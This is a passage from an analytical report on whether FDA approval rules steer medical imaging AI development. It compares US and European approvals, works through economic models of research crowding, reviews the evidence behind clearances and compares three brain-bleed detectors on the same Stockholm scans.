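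Dreyer and Hillis disclose that they know Harrison.ai through "board service and collaborative research". Both also helped write the 2024 paper that gave the chest X-ray counts, and the petition reproduced one of Dreyer's slides as evidence of the gap. The paper, the petition and the article therefore do not independently confirm one another. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of AI products on the European market, also lists the Annalise.ai program with 124 findings. The figure of five may be out of date, because it is unchanged from the 2024 paper and Harrison.ai has gained clearances since its first in 2022.

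The ophthalmology percentages come from Ong and colleagues, who counted 36 programs approved in at least one of three markets. The European Union had approved 35, Australia eight and the United States three. With Australia included, the United States looks less exceptional than it does from the two percentages alone.

The European programs had generally met a lower standard. Ten of the 35 were in the lowest risk class. Seven of the 36 had no published evidence of how well they performed, and none of those seven was on the US market. Some European approvals relied on old data, while all three US programs had been tested at several sites in trials that enrolled patients for the purpose.

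Removing the weakest products does not close the gap. Europe still has 25 programs without those in the lowest risk class, and 29 of the 36 programs had at least some published evidence. Ong and colleagues suspect that payment explains part of the remaining difference, since a US product often depends on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. They also suggest that market factors may matter more than regulation, because a US scheme to speed up review of important new devices had done little to narrow the gap.

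The pathology figure needs more correction. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) included only products approved for sale in Europe or Britain, so its count of 26 excludes any sold only in the United States. Manufacturers had certified 24 of the products themselves under an older European law, without review by an outside body. Only two had been through the stricter process that is replacing it. Among products that had passed outside review, the comparison is closer to two in Europe against one in the United States. Eleven of the 26 had a peer-reviewed study on data from an institution that had not supplied the training data.

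The search behind that figure ended in October 2023. By 2026, *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* identified four US-authorized products that analyze pathology slides, one of which analyzes loose cells rather than tissue. It still found more in Europe.

Dreyer and Hillis chose to count products in two fields where the United States is far behind. In radiology, the number of products is similar. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* searched a European and an American database of radiology and other imaging AI and found 214 products with European certification and 229 with FDA clearance. Radiology products in the two markets differ in how much each is allowed to do. This fits better with the claim that FDA's rules narrow products than with the claim that they keep products out.

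Europe's rules have since become stricter. In a 2025 update of the product survey in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen and colleagues found that 44 new radiology products entered the European market in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They say the likely causes include the new Medical Device Regulation and a crowded market that had put off investors. Of the 173 products they examined, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31% had evidence about effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs.

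Wider availability abroad therefore doesn't show that patients there have better products. Most of the comparisons count approvals, and many of the approved products have little evidence of benefit. In pathology, lower approval standards probably account for most of the gap. They account for less of it in chest X-rays, because the 124-finding program is in Europe's second-highest risk class, for which an outside body must review the evidence. That body still allowed a much broader claim than FDA did, and the catalogue entry lists only three publications for a product that covers 124 findings.

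### Narrowing during review

Harrison.ai says that companies narrow their products in response to FDA's comments, by removing findings or limiting the stated use. If true, this would bring the evidence much closer to showing that approval rules steer development. Harrison.ai also says that FDA does not systematically track these changes, although it does track withdrawn applications and negative decisions.

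The claim is plausible. AZmed, Radiobotics, Quibim and Harrison.ai have told FDA that their US products are narrower than their European ones, and they blamed regulation, according to an analysis of 20 of the comments on the petition (Innolitics, 2026). All four would benefit from lighter rules, but the differences between the two versions of a product are easy to check against its official documents.

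Those documents don't show when the narrowing happened. The manufacturer decides what to claim, as Hillis and colleagues acknowledge, although the rules may influence that decision. A company might plan from the start to claim only three findings because those are the ones US hospitals will pay for. It might also drop findings after meeting with FDA but before applying. Harrison.ai's description strictly applies only when a company removes findings from an application already under review, and no independent count of such cases appears to exist.

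FDA could count the findings removed during review by comparing each application in its files with the final authorization. The count would miss companies that cut back their plans before applying. FDA would also need to record the reason for each removal, because it may have been right to object to a finding that the software often missed. Harrison.ai itself accepts that narrowing is sometimes appropriate.

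Even a large count of narrow products would be better evidence of what companies sell than of what they try to build. *Harrison.Ai CEO Says Radiologists Need Evidence, Not AI Hype*, Rajan's interview with chief executive Aengus Tran, reports that Harrison.ai trained a single model on more than a hundred findings from the beginning. The FDA's rules limited the US version of that model but did not stop the company from developing it.

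Harrison.ai could afford this because it had customers elsewhere, and it now sells in more than 40 countries. A start-up that depends on US hospitals has less reason to train a model on a hundred findings if it expects to sell only five. Such companies would provide the best evidence of steering, but a comparison between Europe and the United States would miss them because they would have no broader version to sell anywhere.

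## The view that developers would crowd together without a regulator

Internet start-ups needed no regulator's approval in the late 1990s, yet so many companies entered the field that people still cite the dot-com bubble as a case of too much money going into one kind of idea. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) uses the bubble to introduce a general theory of how firms choose research problems. In its model, competing firms put too many researchers on the most rewarding problems and too few on the others, even though no rule favors any problem. If the theory fits medical AI, many companies might have followed Viz.ai into stroke alerts whatever the FDA had required.

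### Four causes of crowding

Even without a regulator, developers can end up on the same task because they want the same prize, copy one another's information, or are protecting their reputations. They can also end up there by following a legal precedent, which does require a regulator.

In early models of patent races, such as Loury's from 1979, firms compete for a single invention. Too many enter because each ignores how its own entry lowers the others' chances. Hopenhayn and Squintani kept the race but let a fixed number of researchers choose among many inventions, so crowding into some inventions leaves others neglected.

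Developers can also crowd together by copying each other. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes people who choose one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose but not what they knew. Suppose two companies have already started on stroke alerts, and a third has research that points to pathology. The third may reasonably decide that the two companies' judgment outweighs its own and build a stroke alert too. A fourth company then sees three stroke alerts and can't know that the third company's evidence pointed elsewhere, so a large crowd can form on very little information.

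Managers may also copy each other even when their own information favors a different choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that this can be rational for a manager who worries about how future employers will judge the decision. A manager whose stroke alert fails along with five others can blame the market, while one whose pathology tool fails alone appears to have poor judgment.

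In Harrison.ai's argument about predicates, legal precedent draws developers together. Following a precedent is a form of herding, as are copying and protecting a reputation. Competition for a prize can also crowd developers together without herding, if one task pays so well that each developer would pick it whatever the others did.

A company may also follow an earlier success because it is the best bet available. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models researchers who share all their information and never duplicate a project. The first project in a new field has an expected value of zero, while a follow-up to a success has a positive expected value, so each researcher picks a variation on something that has already worked. New fields then get too little attention, because researchers can drop a field that fails and build on one that succeeds, but whoever goes first counts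 only the value of the first project.

This makes the record of follow-on clearances hard to interpret. A company that admired ContaCT and built an alert for another finding would have behaved much as Mandler describes, but it would also have cited an earlier alert as its predicate. We therefore can't tell from FDA's list whether a company wanted the legal shortcut or was copying an idea that had already been proven.

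### Two researchers and two problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani start with two researchers and two problems, one worth zH and the other a smaller amount, zL. A researcher working alone on either problem solves it with probability p. Two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is higher than p but less than 2p because their efforts partly overlap.

A planner who cared only about the total would compare two arrangements. With both researchers on the better problem, the expected value is q × zH. With one researcher on each problem, it is p × (zH + zL). The planner therefore puts both on the better problem only if

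(q − p) × zH ≥ p × zL.

The left side is what the second researcher adds to the better problem, and the right side is what that researcher would have achieved on the other problem.

Researchers who choose for themselves make a different comparison. If both work on the better problem, each expects half of the total, or q × zH / 2. A researcher who leaves for the other problem expects p × zL. Both stay on the better problem if

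q × zH / 2 ≥ p × zL.

This condition is easier to meet, because each researcher's half includes some value that the other would have produced anyway.

Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.75, and the problems are worth 150 and 100. A researcher expects 56.25 from joining a rival on the better problem and 50 from working alone on the other, so both choose the better problem. Their expected total is 112.5, whereas splitting up would give 125. Joining the rival gains a researcher 6.25 but lowers the rival's expected return by 18.75, a net loss to society of 12.5. The better problem has the higher expected return whether or not the rival is working on it, so neither researcher is herding.

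But crowding isn't always wasteful. With these probabilities and a second problem worth 100, the researchers crowd onto the better problem whenever it is worth at least 133, and a planner would also assign them all to it once it is worth 200. If faster stroke treatment is worth far more than the alternatives, several companies should work on it.

### Problems that could have waited

In this example, crowding wastes 10% of the possible value. The loss can be much larger when researchers move from one problem to the next, because a good problem that nobody solves now can still be solved later.

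Hopenhayn and Squintani first show this with a two-period example. Suppose the problems are worth 3 and 1, with p at 3/8 and q at 1/2. In a single period, a planner would be indifferent between splitting the researchers up and doubling them up on the better problem, since both have an expected value of 1.5. Now add a second period, in which both researchers work on the best problem left. Splitting up at the start is worth about 2.55 over the two periods and doubling up is worth 2.5, because splitting up is more likely to leave the better problem for the second period. The researchers double up anyway, because anyone who leaves the better problem for later has to share the benefit with a rival.

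In the full model there are many problems, new ones keep arriving, and a researcher pays a fixed cost to start on any of them. When someone solves a problem, everybody working on it has to pay that cost again to start on another.

Suppose the least valuable problem anyone works on is worth 100, another is worth 150, and starting on a problem costs 1. The better problem attracts 50 researchers. Solving it yields 150, but then 50 people each pay 1 to start on something else, which leaves 100, so competition has used up the better problem's entire advantage. The same happens with every other problem worth more than 100, so all the research together is worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem.

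Making switching cheaper doesn't help, because more researchers crowd in until the advantage is gone. In a rough calculation from estimated patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the market achieves about 28% of the best possible value when each start costs 1 million, and about 17% as the cost approaches zero. By contrast, they estimate that the gain from the best allocation is at most about 20% when researchers cannot move at all. The bias disappears if switching is entirely free and researchers do not get in each other's way, because everyone should then work on the best problem first and move down the list together, as they do in the market.

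Medical AI differs from the model in ways that probably reduce the loss. A second stroke alert is still useful after the first one reaches hospitals. Solving one problem can also open up others, which Hopenhayn and Squintani mention but leave out of their calculations. The model fixes the number of researchers, whereas investors can pay for more developers when opportunities improve. The percentages are therefore more useful as evidence that crowding could cause significant losses than as estimates of the losses in medicine.

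In the model, firms respond to ease and cost as well as value, so the most rewarding problems need not be the most important. If two problems are equally valuable, too many researchers choose the easier one. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite a related 2020 model by Lee, in which a valuable but difficult problem can attract too few researchers. A market without a regulator could therefore produce the same crowding around simple tasks that Harrison.ai blames on FDA. Hospitals would still want some proof that a product worked, so easily certified tasks would keep some of their appeal.

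### How approval moves the crowd

A small extension of the two-problem example illustrates how approval and competition might interact. The extension does not come from Hopenhayn and Squintani.

In this example, p is still 0.5 and q is still 0.75, but success means a finished product that is ready for review. An easy task is worth 100 and has a 0.9 chance of approval. A hard task is worth 150 and has a 0.4 chance. A finished product is therefore worth an average of 90 to its developer on the easy task and 60 on the hard one. A firm expects 33.75 from joining its rival on the easy task and 30 from working alone on the hard one, so both firms choose the easy task.

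If both tasks had a 0.9 chance of approval, a finished product for the hard task would be worth 135. A firm would expect about 50.6 from joining its rival on the hard task and 45 from working alone on the easy one, so both firms would choose the hard task.

| Chance that the hard task is approved | What the two firms do | Expected total value | Expected total if they split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both choose the easy task | 67.5 | 75 |
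| 0.6 | One chooses each task | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | Both choose the hard task | 101.25 | 112.5 |

The regulator is steering these firms, because changing the chance of approval changes which tasks they choose. But they crowd onto one task in both the top and bottom rows, wasting a tenth of the possible value each time. The crowding comes from competition, although the chance of approval determines which task they choose. A lower chance of approval can even reduce crowding, as in the middle row. Between 0.45 and 0.8, it offsets enough of the hard task's extra value for the firms to split up.

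The table also assumes that every finished product would be worth its full value if approved. A low chance of approval may reflect products that do not work. Suppose only 40% of the finished products for the hard task help patients, and the regulator approves exactly those. A finished product is then worth 60 to society as well as to the firm, so the developers are right to be discouraged. If the regulator raised the chance of approval to 90% by letting useless products through, and hospitals could not tell which products worked, both firms would switch to the hard task and the expected benefit would fall from 67.5 to 45.

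### Clustering on the easier technology

Choi and Gerlach (2011), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, describe another way firms can crowd onto an easier task. Two firms need two technologies to make one product, and whoever invents a technology first can patent it. In their example, the product is worth 1, the easy technology always succeeds, the hard one succeeds half the time, and the firms have two periods.

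The firms complete the product with probability 7/8 if they divide the work at the start, but only 3/4 if both start on the easy technology. Both still start on the easy one because the firm that patents it can demand half of the product's value from a rival that invents the other part. If its rival starts on the easy technology, a firm has an expected payoff of 0.375 from doing the same, against 0.344 from starting on the hard one. A firm with no rival would not have this reason to prefer one technology over the other.

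This mechanism works only when products depend on each other's patents. It fits most medical AI poorly, since a hospital can use a wrist-fracture detector without buying a stroke-alert tool.

Economists also disagree about whether competition favors easy projects. Choi and Gerlach cite three models from the 1980s in which winner-takes-all races push firms toward projects that are too risky, and a later model by Cabral in which firms take too little risk. The theory shows that developers could crowd onto easy tasks without a regulator, but their choice depends on how the market rewards them.

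### The benefits of duplication

The calculations so far treat a second success on the same task as worthless. One reason to doubt this is that research often fails, so it can make sense to have several teams trying at once. *The simple economics of research portfolios* makes this case, though it notes that similar scientists with similar projects will often duplicate one another's successes.

The other reason is price. In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) models firms that choose among several approaches to the same innovation. Only one approach will work, nobody knows which, and some cost more to pursue than others. There are no patents, so every firm that picked the right approach can sell the result. A single successful firm charges a monopoly price, but competition lowers the price if several succeed. Duplication therefore benefits buyers in a way that Hopenhayn and Squintani's model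 leaves out.

Cheap approaches still attract more firms than expensive ones in Letina's model, and in a large class of markets firms explore too few approaches overall. Letina recommends subsidies for projects with high costs and high potential payoffs. Stronger competition also corrects part of the problem, because firms duplicate each other less and try a wider range of approaches when rivalry cuts their profits. A merger reduces both duplication and variety. In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked Lockheed Martin's merger with Northrop Grumman partly because it feared a loss of variety in defense research.

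The firms in Letina's model are all trying to produce the same thing, so it applies more directly to companies building rival stroke alerts than to a company deciding whether to work on stroke or pathology. The model suggests that a hospital with several stroke alerts to choose from should pay less.

Medical AI offers some indirect evidence of this. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, linked FDA authorizations to company accounts for firms in radiology, cardiovascular medicine and neurology. Firms that brought AI devices to market had higher output per worker. Their profit margins improved less clearly, and the improvement disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Shermatov and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with new competitors pushing prices down. Weak margins could also have other causes, such as hospitals'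 reluctance to pay for AI at all.

### Whether firms copy their rivals

Theories that firms copy one another are hard to test because firms in the same industry face the same news. If ten companies raise their research budgets after a technical breakthrough, they may be responding to the breakthrough rather than to each other.

Rind, Abbassi and colleagues (2023), in *Industry influence on firms' R&D and innovation*, tried to separate the two explanations with 54,393 yearly observations of US-listed firms from 1991 to 2015. They compared each firm's research spending, as a share of its assets, with the average for its industry. Firms did follow their peers, and the result held up in statistical tests designed to rule out shared causes. But the effect was significant only where competition was strong, and Rind and colleagues found no evidence that firms copied their peers because they thought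 those peers were better informed. This fits a race for the same prize better than it fits Banerjee's model.

The firms that followed their peers also had higher market values and more patents later on. Following rivals apparently benefited these firms, though this doesn't show that it benefited anyone else.

The study measures how much firms spend on research, not which projects they choose. Two companies could raise their budgets together and work on different diseases. The sample also consists of listed companies, while many medical AI developers are privately owned start-ups. Investors and managers at a start-up may have more reason to protect their reputations by choosing the same projects as others, but the data cannot show whether they do.

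### Data, equipment and payment

Developers may also have gone into radiology for reasons that had little to do with the FDA or what other developers were doing. Hospital scans, unlike most pathology slides, were already digital when deep learning became practical.

Labeled data made some tasks easier to attempt than others. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released more than 100,000 chest X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A team with a public dataset like this can build a prototype without first persuading a hospital to share its records. The 2025 update of *Artificial intelligence in radiology* lists standardized datasets, common diseases and well-established diagnostic tasks as likely reasons chest products have the most evidence of clinical benefit.

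Public data explains only part of the crowding. In 2019, the RSNA published a large set of brain CT scans labeled for bleeding, but the FDA had already cleared Aidoc's alert for the same condition. Dataset organizers also choose diseases that interest researchers and companies, so popular tasks attract data too. And a company that wants approval usually needs better labels than software can extract from radiology reports.

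Private data may matter more. Shermatov and colleagues found that research collaborations made firms more likely to bring an AI device to market. Collaborations with other companies and with health care providers had the largest effects, and academic collaborations had the smallest. They note that clinical partners can supply patient data and medical expertise that a technology firm lacks. The finding helps explain which firms succeed, but not why they chose particular tasks.

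Established equipment makers had an even simpler reason to choose radiology. They already sold the scanners, and they had engineers, customers and a supply of images before they added any AI.

Starting on October 1, 2020, Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 extra for a stroke case in which they used ContaCT. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, set the amount in its hospital payment rule for fiscal 2021.

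The payments came too late to have attracted the first followers. FDA cleared Aidoc's alert for brain bleeding in August 2018 and RapidAI's alert for blocked brain arteries in July 2020. Both companies must have begun work well before the payments started, although they may have hoped that some insurer would eventually pay. The payments could have encouraged later entrants, and their timing matches the peak in radiology's share of new entries in 2020-2022. But triage alerts of every kind account for only 86 of the 1,230 radiology entries, so extra money for one kind can explain little of radiology's lead.

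A device also needs FDA authorization before it can qualify for this kind of Medicare payment, so companies that choose products based on payment still have to choose ones that FDA will authorize.

### Europe as a test

If American legal precedents were the main cause of crowding, developers should have chosen a different mix of tasks for Europe. Medical devices sold there need a CE mark, which declares that they meet European rules, but they don't need an FDA predicate.

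European radiology products are also concentrated in a few areas. Of the 100 CE-marked products in the 2021 survey in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 92 were for the brain and nervous system, the chest, the breast, or muscles and bones. Most performed one specific task. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* counted 144 products in 2021. Over 40 were for the chest, and only neurology had more. By March 2023 there were 173 products, and neurology was still the largest group.

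Europe and the US also have some similar gaps. None of the chest products in the 2021 European count had been developed and certified specifically for children, and few US devices have labels that specifically cover them. FDA's rules cannot be the reason for the European gap.

A direct comparison with the United States is harder because FDA's list records product codes and review panels but not parts of the body. The software's tasks can be compared loosely, however. In the 2021 European survey, the most common main task was measurement, such as outlining a brain region and calculating its volume, with 33 products. On FDA's list, the two codes for general image-processing software, which include many measuring tools, make up more than half of the radiology entries that are not scanners. In both markets, much of the software does more routine work than the alerts and disease detectors that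 get more attention in arguments about crowding.

The two markets contain many of the same products, which weakens the similarity as evidence. FDA had cleared 51 of the 100 products in the 2021 survey, and their makers may have chosen those tasks with FDA in mind. The European catalogue also covers only radiology, so it cannot show whether radiology would lead other specialties under different rules. But it leaves out AI that scanner makers build into their machines to reconstruct images, so the equipment business cannot account for the concentration on the brain and chest.

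Europe also regulates medical AI, so even a perfect match between the two markets would be evidence only against explanations specific to the United States, such as predicates. The products with the least outside review provide a better test. About a third of the products in the 2021 survey were in class I, Europe's lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certified their own products. The survey found that similar products were sometimes in different classes, including software that detects blocked brain arteries, as ContaCT does. At least some companies therefore entered the stroke market in Europe without needing a predicate or having an outside body check their evidence first.

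*A trustworthy AI reality-check* identified 14 products in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Judging by their names and stated uses, seven examine the chest or lungs, three examine the prostate, and none examines the brain, even though brain products were the largest group in the market as a whole. Developers of brain software may have preferred measuring tools because those face lighter review, which would be a form of steering. Or they may have built them because neurologists wanted them, and ended up in a lower class as a result.

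The published counts don't break down the body areas by risk class, but a researcher with access to the catalogue could. If self-certified products were distributed across body areas in the same way as externally reviewed ones, it would be harder to argue that review determines which diseases developers choose. The researcher would have to exclude products that also had FDA clearance and ask the remaining companies whether they had ever planned to sell in the United States.

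## The view that narrow approvals are worth their cost

Cut-down products may be acceptable if separate review of each finding protects patients. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians, asked its members that January for their opinions on Harrison.ai's petition. Most of the radiologists who responded thought separate review was worth keeping. Respondents said that one clearance doesn't show that a company can make a good product for another part of the body, type of scan or finding.

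On this view, each of the 124 findings that a piece of software looks for is a separate claim about what it can detect, and some of those claims can be false even when the average detection rate is good. Suppose the software catches 92% of cases for 120 of the findings and 30% for the other four. Its average across findings is still 90%. If one of the four is a collapsed lung, a doctor who relies on the average will trust the software on a finding that it usually misses.

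Buyers can see from a product's stated use which claims somebody tested. The American College of Radiology pointed out that the summaries FDA publishes after 510(k) clearances are the public's main source of information about a device's performance and limitations. Products exempt from clearance would have had no such summary, so hospitals would have had to do more of the checking. A large hospital might have managed that, but most practices would have had to rely on the manufacturer's claims, and insurers don't pay radiologists to test software.

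The summaries give buyers less information than this argument assumes. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 174 documented tests across several institutions, patient groups or types of equipment, or on outside data. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the summaries for 49 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity. Neither measure applies to some devices, such as noise-reduction software.

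### Where the two organizations would relax the rules

The American College of Radiology said that if FDA granted a modified exemption, a company with a cleared detector for chest CT could reasonably skip review for an abdominal CT detector. It said a company with a cleared chest X-ray detector should not be able to skip review for a chest CT detector, because software handles flat images and three-dimensional scans very differently. It also said that clearance of a narrow product should not exempt a product built on a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks), unless the new product does a similar specific job.

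It also suggested that FDA could rely on standalone studies instead of reader studies if the software's only users were doctors qualified to interpret the images without it. Harrison.ai has asked for a similar change. In return, the organization wanted manufacturers to publish a summary of each exempt product and join a national registry that compares performance across hospitals.

The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, took a stricter position in its *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026). It would exempt only clearly low-risk tools with a "narrowly defined intended use" and established technology. It wanted FDA to require evidence of benefit to patients, as well as accuracy on stored scans, for any tool that informs clinical decisions.

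Its main example was older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Clinics adopted it widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found that it led doctors to call back more women for further tests and raised more false alarms, without clearly reducing deaths. One large study found that radiologists using it detected no more cancers than those without it.

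But the FDA kept this software in class III until 2020, so the software had to pass a stricter review than 510(k). The example therefore supports asking for evidence about patients more than it supports keeping 510(k) review.

### How little evidence a clearance can require

Many defenders of review think the FDA already asks for too little. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device authorized up to December 5, 2025. They ran automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, combining each device and its maker with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also searched for papers that cited trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages.

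Researchers matched 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate measure, and in three it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients would experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Radiology had the most devices (1,059) but only three registered trials of any kind, while the 126 cardiovascular devices had 12.

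The true number of outcome trials is probably higher than three. A trial that started after clearance would not be on the FDA page, so only the PubMed search could find it, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could not read every summary in full. The 1,357 devices also include many scanners with AI noise reduction, for which few people would expect a trial measuring deaths. But even if the true number were 30, about 98% of the devices would have no outcome trial.

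Many devices also don't meet the much lower standard of having any study of clinical performance in their public documents. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, checked the documents for 903 devices and found such a study for 505 (55.9%). According to the documents, nobody had done one for 218 devices, and there was no information either way for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomized, and about half the documents didn't describe the study's design. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a median sample size of 300 among devices that reported one, the same as the number of scans Viz.ai used for ContaCT.

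The choice of predicate raises another doubt. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next. The pattern was similar in 2024, when 50 of the 141 cited predicates were missing from FDA's AI list, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

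Equivalence to a device without AI is weak evidence that a trained model works. But the special controls for triage software do require test results, so the legal scholar Kim (2026) overstates the case in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* by describing 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements.

Kim's more specific criticism is that the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls that address AI. In Alshahrani's later count, the five largest were general image-processing software and scanners. The lightest rules therefore apply mostly to general tools, while the detection and triage products that Harrison.ai mainly complains about face more specific rules. Both complaints can be right because they are largely about different products.

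### Three detectors for the same kind of bleeding

If the FDA's evidence requirements are too weak, products it has cleared for the same task may differ greatly in quality. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* with three FDA-cleared programs that detect bleeding in the brain. Each program analyzed the same 3,902 emergency head CT scans, taken at a Stockholm hospital between August and December 2022.

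Two radiologists had already read each scan, the first usually a trainee on call and the second a fully qualified specialist a few days later. If either radiologist or any program had suspected bleeding, the researchers examined the scan again. They confirmed bleeding on 176 scans. Aidoc let the researchers name its product, while the other two companies asked to remain anonymous.

| | Bleeds caught, of 176 | Bleeds missed | False alarms |
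|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 159 (90.3%) | 17 | 39 |
| Anonymous product A | 108 (61.4%) | 68 | 105 |
| Anonymous product B | 112 (63.6%) | 64 | 94 |
| First radiologist | 152 (86.4%) | 24 | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 168 (95.5%) | 8 | 17 |

In most of its false alarms, product A misidentified the membrane between the two halves of the brain, or the large vein beside it, as blood.

These scans came from one hospital and one manufacturer's scanners, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. Nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called clear, and any bleeds among them would lower all their scores. But all three programs analyzed the same scans, so differences between patients can't explain the gap between Aidoc and the others.

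Several companies working on the same task can help patients a great deal, provided that buyers can tell the products apart. A hospital that picked one of the three programs at random could expect it to miss about 50 of the 176 bleeds, while a hospital that tested all three and bought the best would have a program that missed 17. In the two-researcher model of crowding, by contrast, a second success on the same task adds nothing.

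Buyers usually can't compare rival products from the FDA's documents, because each company tests its product on different scans. The same problem affects software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of those products, concludes that clearance doesn't show that rival products give comparable results. Without comparative tests, a new entrant may just add another weak product that hospitals could choose by mistake.

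### Narrow rules and demanding rules

The hardest objection for defenders of the current system is that a narrow rule can still require little useful evidence. ContaCT and the three US eye-screening programs all have narrow stated uses, but only the makers of the eye programs enrolled patients to test them. The argument for testing each finding separately doesn't show that the tests FDA accepts are good enough.

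A broad product could also face a demanding test. Researchers could randomly assign patients to have their scans read with or without the software and then compare the two groups' health. One trial could cover all 124 findings and measure whether patients benefit, which the National Center for Health Research thinks matters most. But it would reveal almost nothing about rare findings, and a benefit from the common ones could hide a harm from the others. A regulator would need two kinds of evidence to learn both whether patients benefit and which findings the software misses.

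To make tests more rigorous, Kim proposes a new center within FDA that would regulate medical AI separately from other devices, maintain medical datasets and develop benchmarks. As a smaller step, Kim would require any AI device that claims a predicate to perform at least as well as the predicate on recent data that the developer had not used for training. Such a rule could have exposed the gap between the three brain-bleed detectors before hospitals bought them. A task would also become easier to certify once a good dataset existed for it, so the center's choice of datasets could itself steer developers.

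Kim would also let the FDA refuse a device because of what it can do beyond its stated use. Stroke-alert software contains a model that has learned to recognize strokes, and doctors may come to treat its alerts as diagnoses, contrary to the label. A narrow stated use therefore may not keep a product within what its maker tested. But Kim's remedy could prevent companies from selling a restricted version of a broad model, which is how Harrison.ai entered the US market.

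### Harm from missing products and from bad ones

Critics of strict review reply that it harms patients nobody can identify. FDA may get a report when a bad product injures a patient, but no report lists the patients whom an unavailable product would have helped. FDA accepts part of this argument. Its *Medical Device Safety Action Plan*, which Kim cites, treats it as a safety problem when patients can't get a device that might save their lives. Kim objects to FDA using this reasoning to justify less testing before sale.

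Most harm from bad imaging AI products also goes unrecorded. The American College of Radiology explains that a radiologist who disagrees with the software normally writes the correct finding in the patient's report and doesn't tell the FDA. If the radiologist wrongly agrees with the software, there may be nothing to report until much later.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also found that most recalls involved products without clinical validation.

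Much of that gap may have other causes. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study. The plausible ranges were about 2% to 17% and about 1% to 13%, respectively, so it isn't possible to tell from these data how much the studies themselves matter.

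The Stockholm scans give a better idea of both kinds of harm. Aidoc's program flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, with about two false alarms for each bleed it flagged. Product B flagged only three of the 24, with about 31 false alarms for each. A rule that kept both products out would harm patients, although the second radiologist caught 16 of the 24 missed bleeds within days. If a rule let both in without a comparison, hospitals would have to discover the difference for themselves.

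### What defenders accept about steering

Defenders of review largely accept that approval rules influence developers. Kim suggests that companies may choose products that fit existing class II categories to avoid premarket approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that investors value AI health start-ups far more for reaching milestones such as FDA clearance than for evidence that patients benefit. The American College of Radiology expected the proposed exemption to influence companies too, because a company could seek an easy clearance just to avoid review of a harder product later.

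Defenders of narrow approvals don't accept that lighter review would lead companies to more valuable work. A company that looks for the cheapest route to market now might do the same under lighter review, and release a broad product with little testing.

Stricter rules could steer developers too. If the FDA required evidence that stroke alerts benefit patients, as the National Center for Health Research wants, companies would have less reason to build alerts instead of diagnostic tools. But the center would allow exemptions for low-risk tools with narrow uses, which would give developers a new reason to choose simple measuring software over both alerts and diagnostic tools.

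## Whether changing an approval rule changes what gets developed

In 1994 the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from class III, the strictest class, to class II, while extended-wear lenses stayed in class III. Because the two products are so alike, a researcher can compare what companies did with each after the announcement. Comparisons like this can test the assumptions that Harrison.ai and its opponents both make about how developers would respond to a different rule.

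*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) collected as many cases of FDA moving a device type to a lower class as the agency's records allowed. In 12 of them, FDA moved the device type from class III to class II on its own initiative. In a larger group, mostly from 1996 and 1998, it moved simple devices such as ventilator tubing from class II to class I, where most products need no review before sale. Rogers left out moves from class III to class II that companies had petitioned for. Patents for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that some companies already had inventions waiting.

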